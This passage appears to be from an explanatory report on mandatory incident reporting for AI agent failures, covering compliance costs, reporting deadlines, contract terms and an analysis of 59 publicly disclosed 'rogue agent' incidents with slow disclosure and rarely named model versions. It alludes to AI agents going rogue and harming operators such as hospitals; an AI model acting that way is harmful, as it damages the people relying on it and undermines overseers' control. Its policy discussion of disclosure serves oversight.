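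Cost is another concern. Eurasia Review says independent testing, protected logs and careful reporting take expertise and equipment, so standards that only the largest laboratories can meet would exclude smaller teams. It suggests common templates, shared testing facilities and narrowly defined reports. Lawmakers could also limit the heavier duties to large providers, as California does with some of its rules. That would help small companies, but their software can harm a hospital just as badly as a large provider's can.

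Companies also need time to find out what happened. A company that reports early may blame the wrong component or worry organisations that were never at risk. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, called disclosure "a balancing act" in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, though he thought the typical delay was far too long. The AI Act deals with this by allowing an incomplete first report. Such a report could also work for operators, who can often take precautions before anyone knows the cause.

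A reporting deadline that starts when a provider becomes aware of an incident gives the provider a reason not to look for incidents. A company that searches its old records may find hundreds of events that it then has to report, while a competitor that doesn't search would have nothing to report. The AI Act's monitoring duty partly addresses this for high-risk systems. For other systems, a reporting rule would work better if it also required providers to search for problems, or protected those that reported what they found.

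Deployers could also get much of this information by contract. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a NIST workshop saw a need for stronger terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. A hospital could ask for notice of every new snapshot, a named contact and figures for its own patients. A large hospital group might get such terms, but a small clinic or a single developer usually has to accept the provider's standard ones.

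Voluntary disclosure has so far left out even basic facts. IT Brew describes an analysis by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and the exact model and version were disclosed for only 12% of the incidents, or about seven. The analysis excludes undisclosed incidents, and nearly all the incidents in it predate OpenAI's reporting procedure and the agencies' guidance, so practice may have improved since. Providers usually know which version was running, so requiring them to name it would take little effort and would at least let operators check whether they were using the same one.
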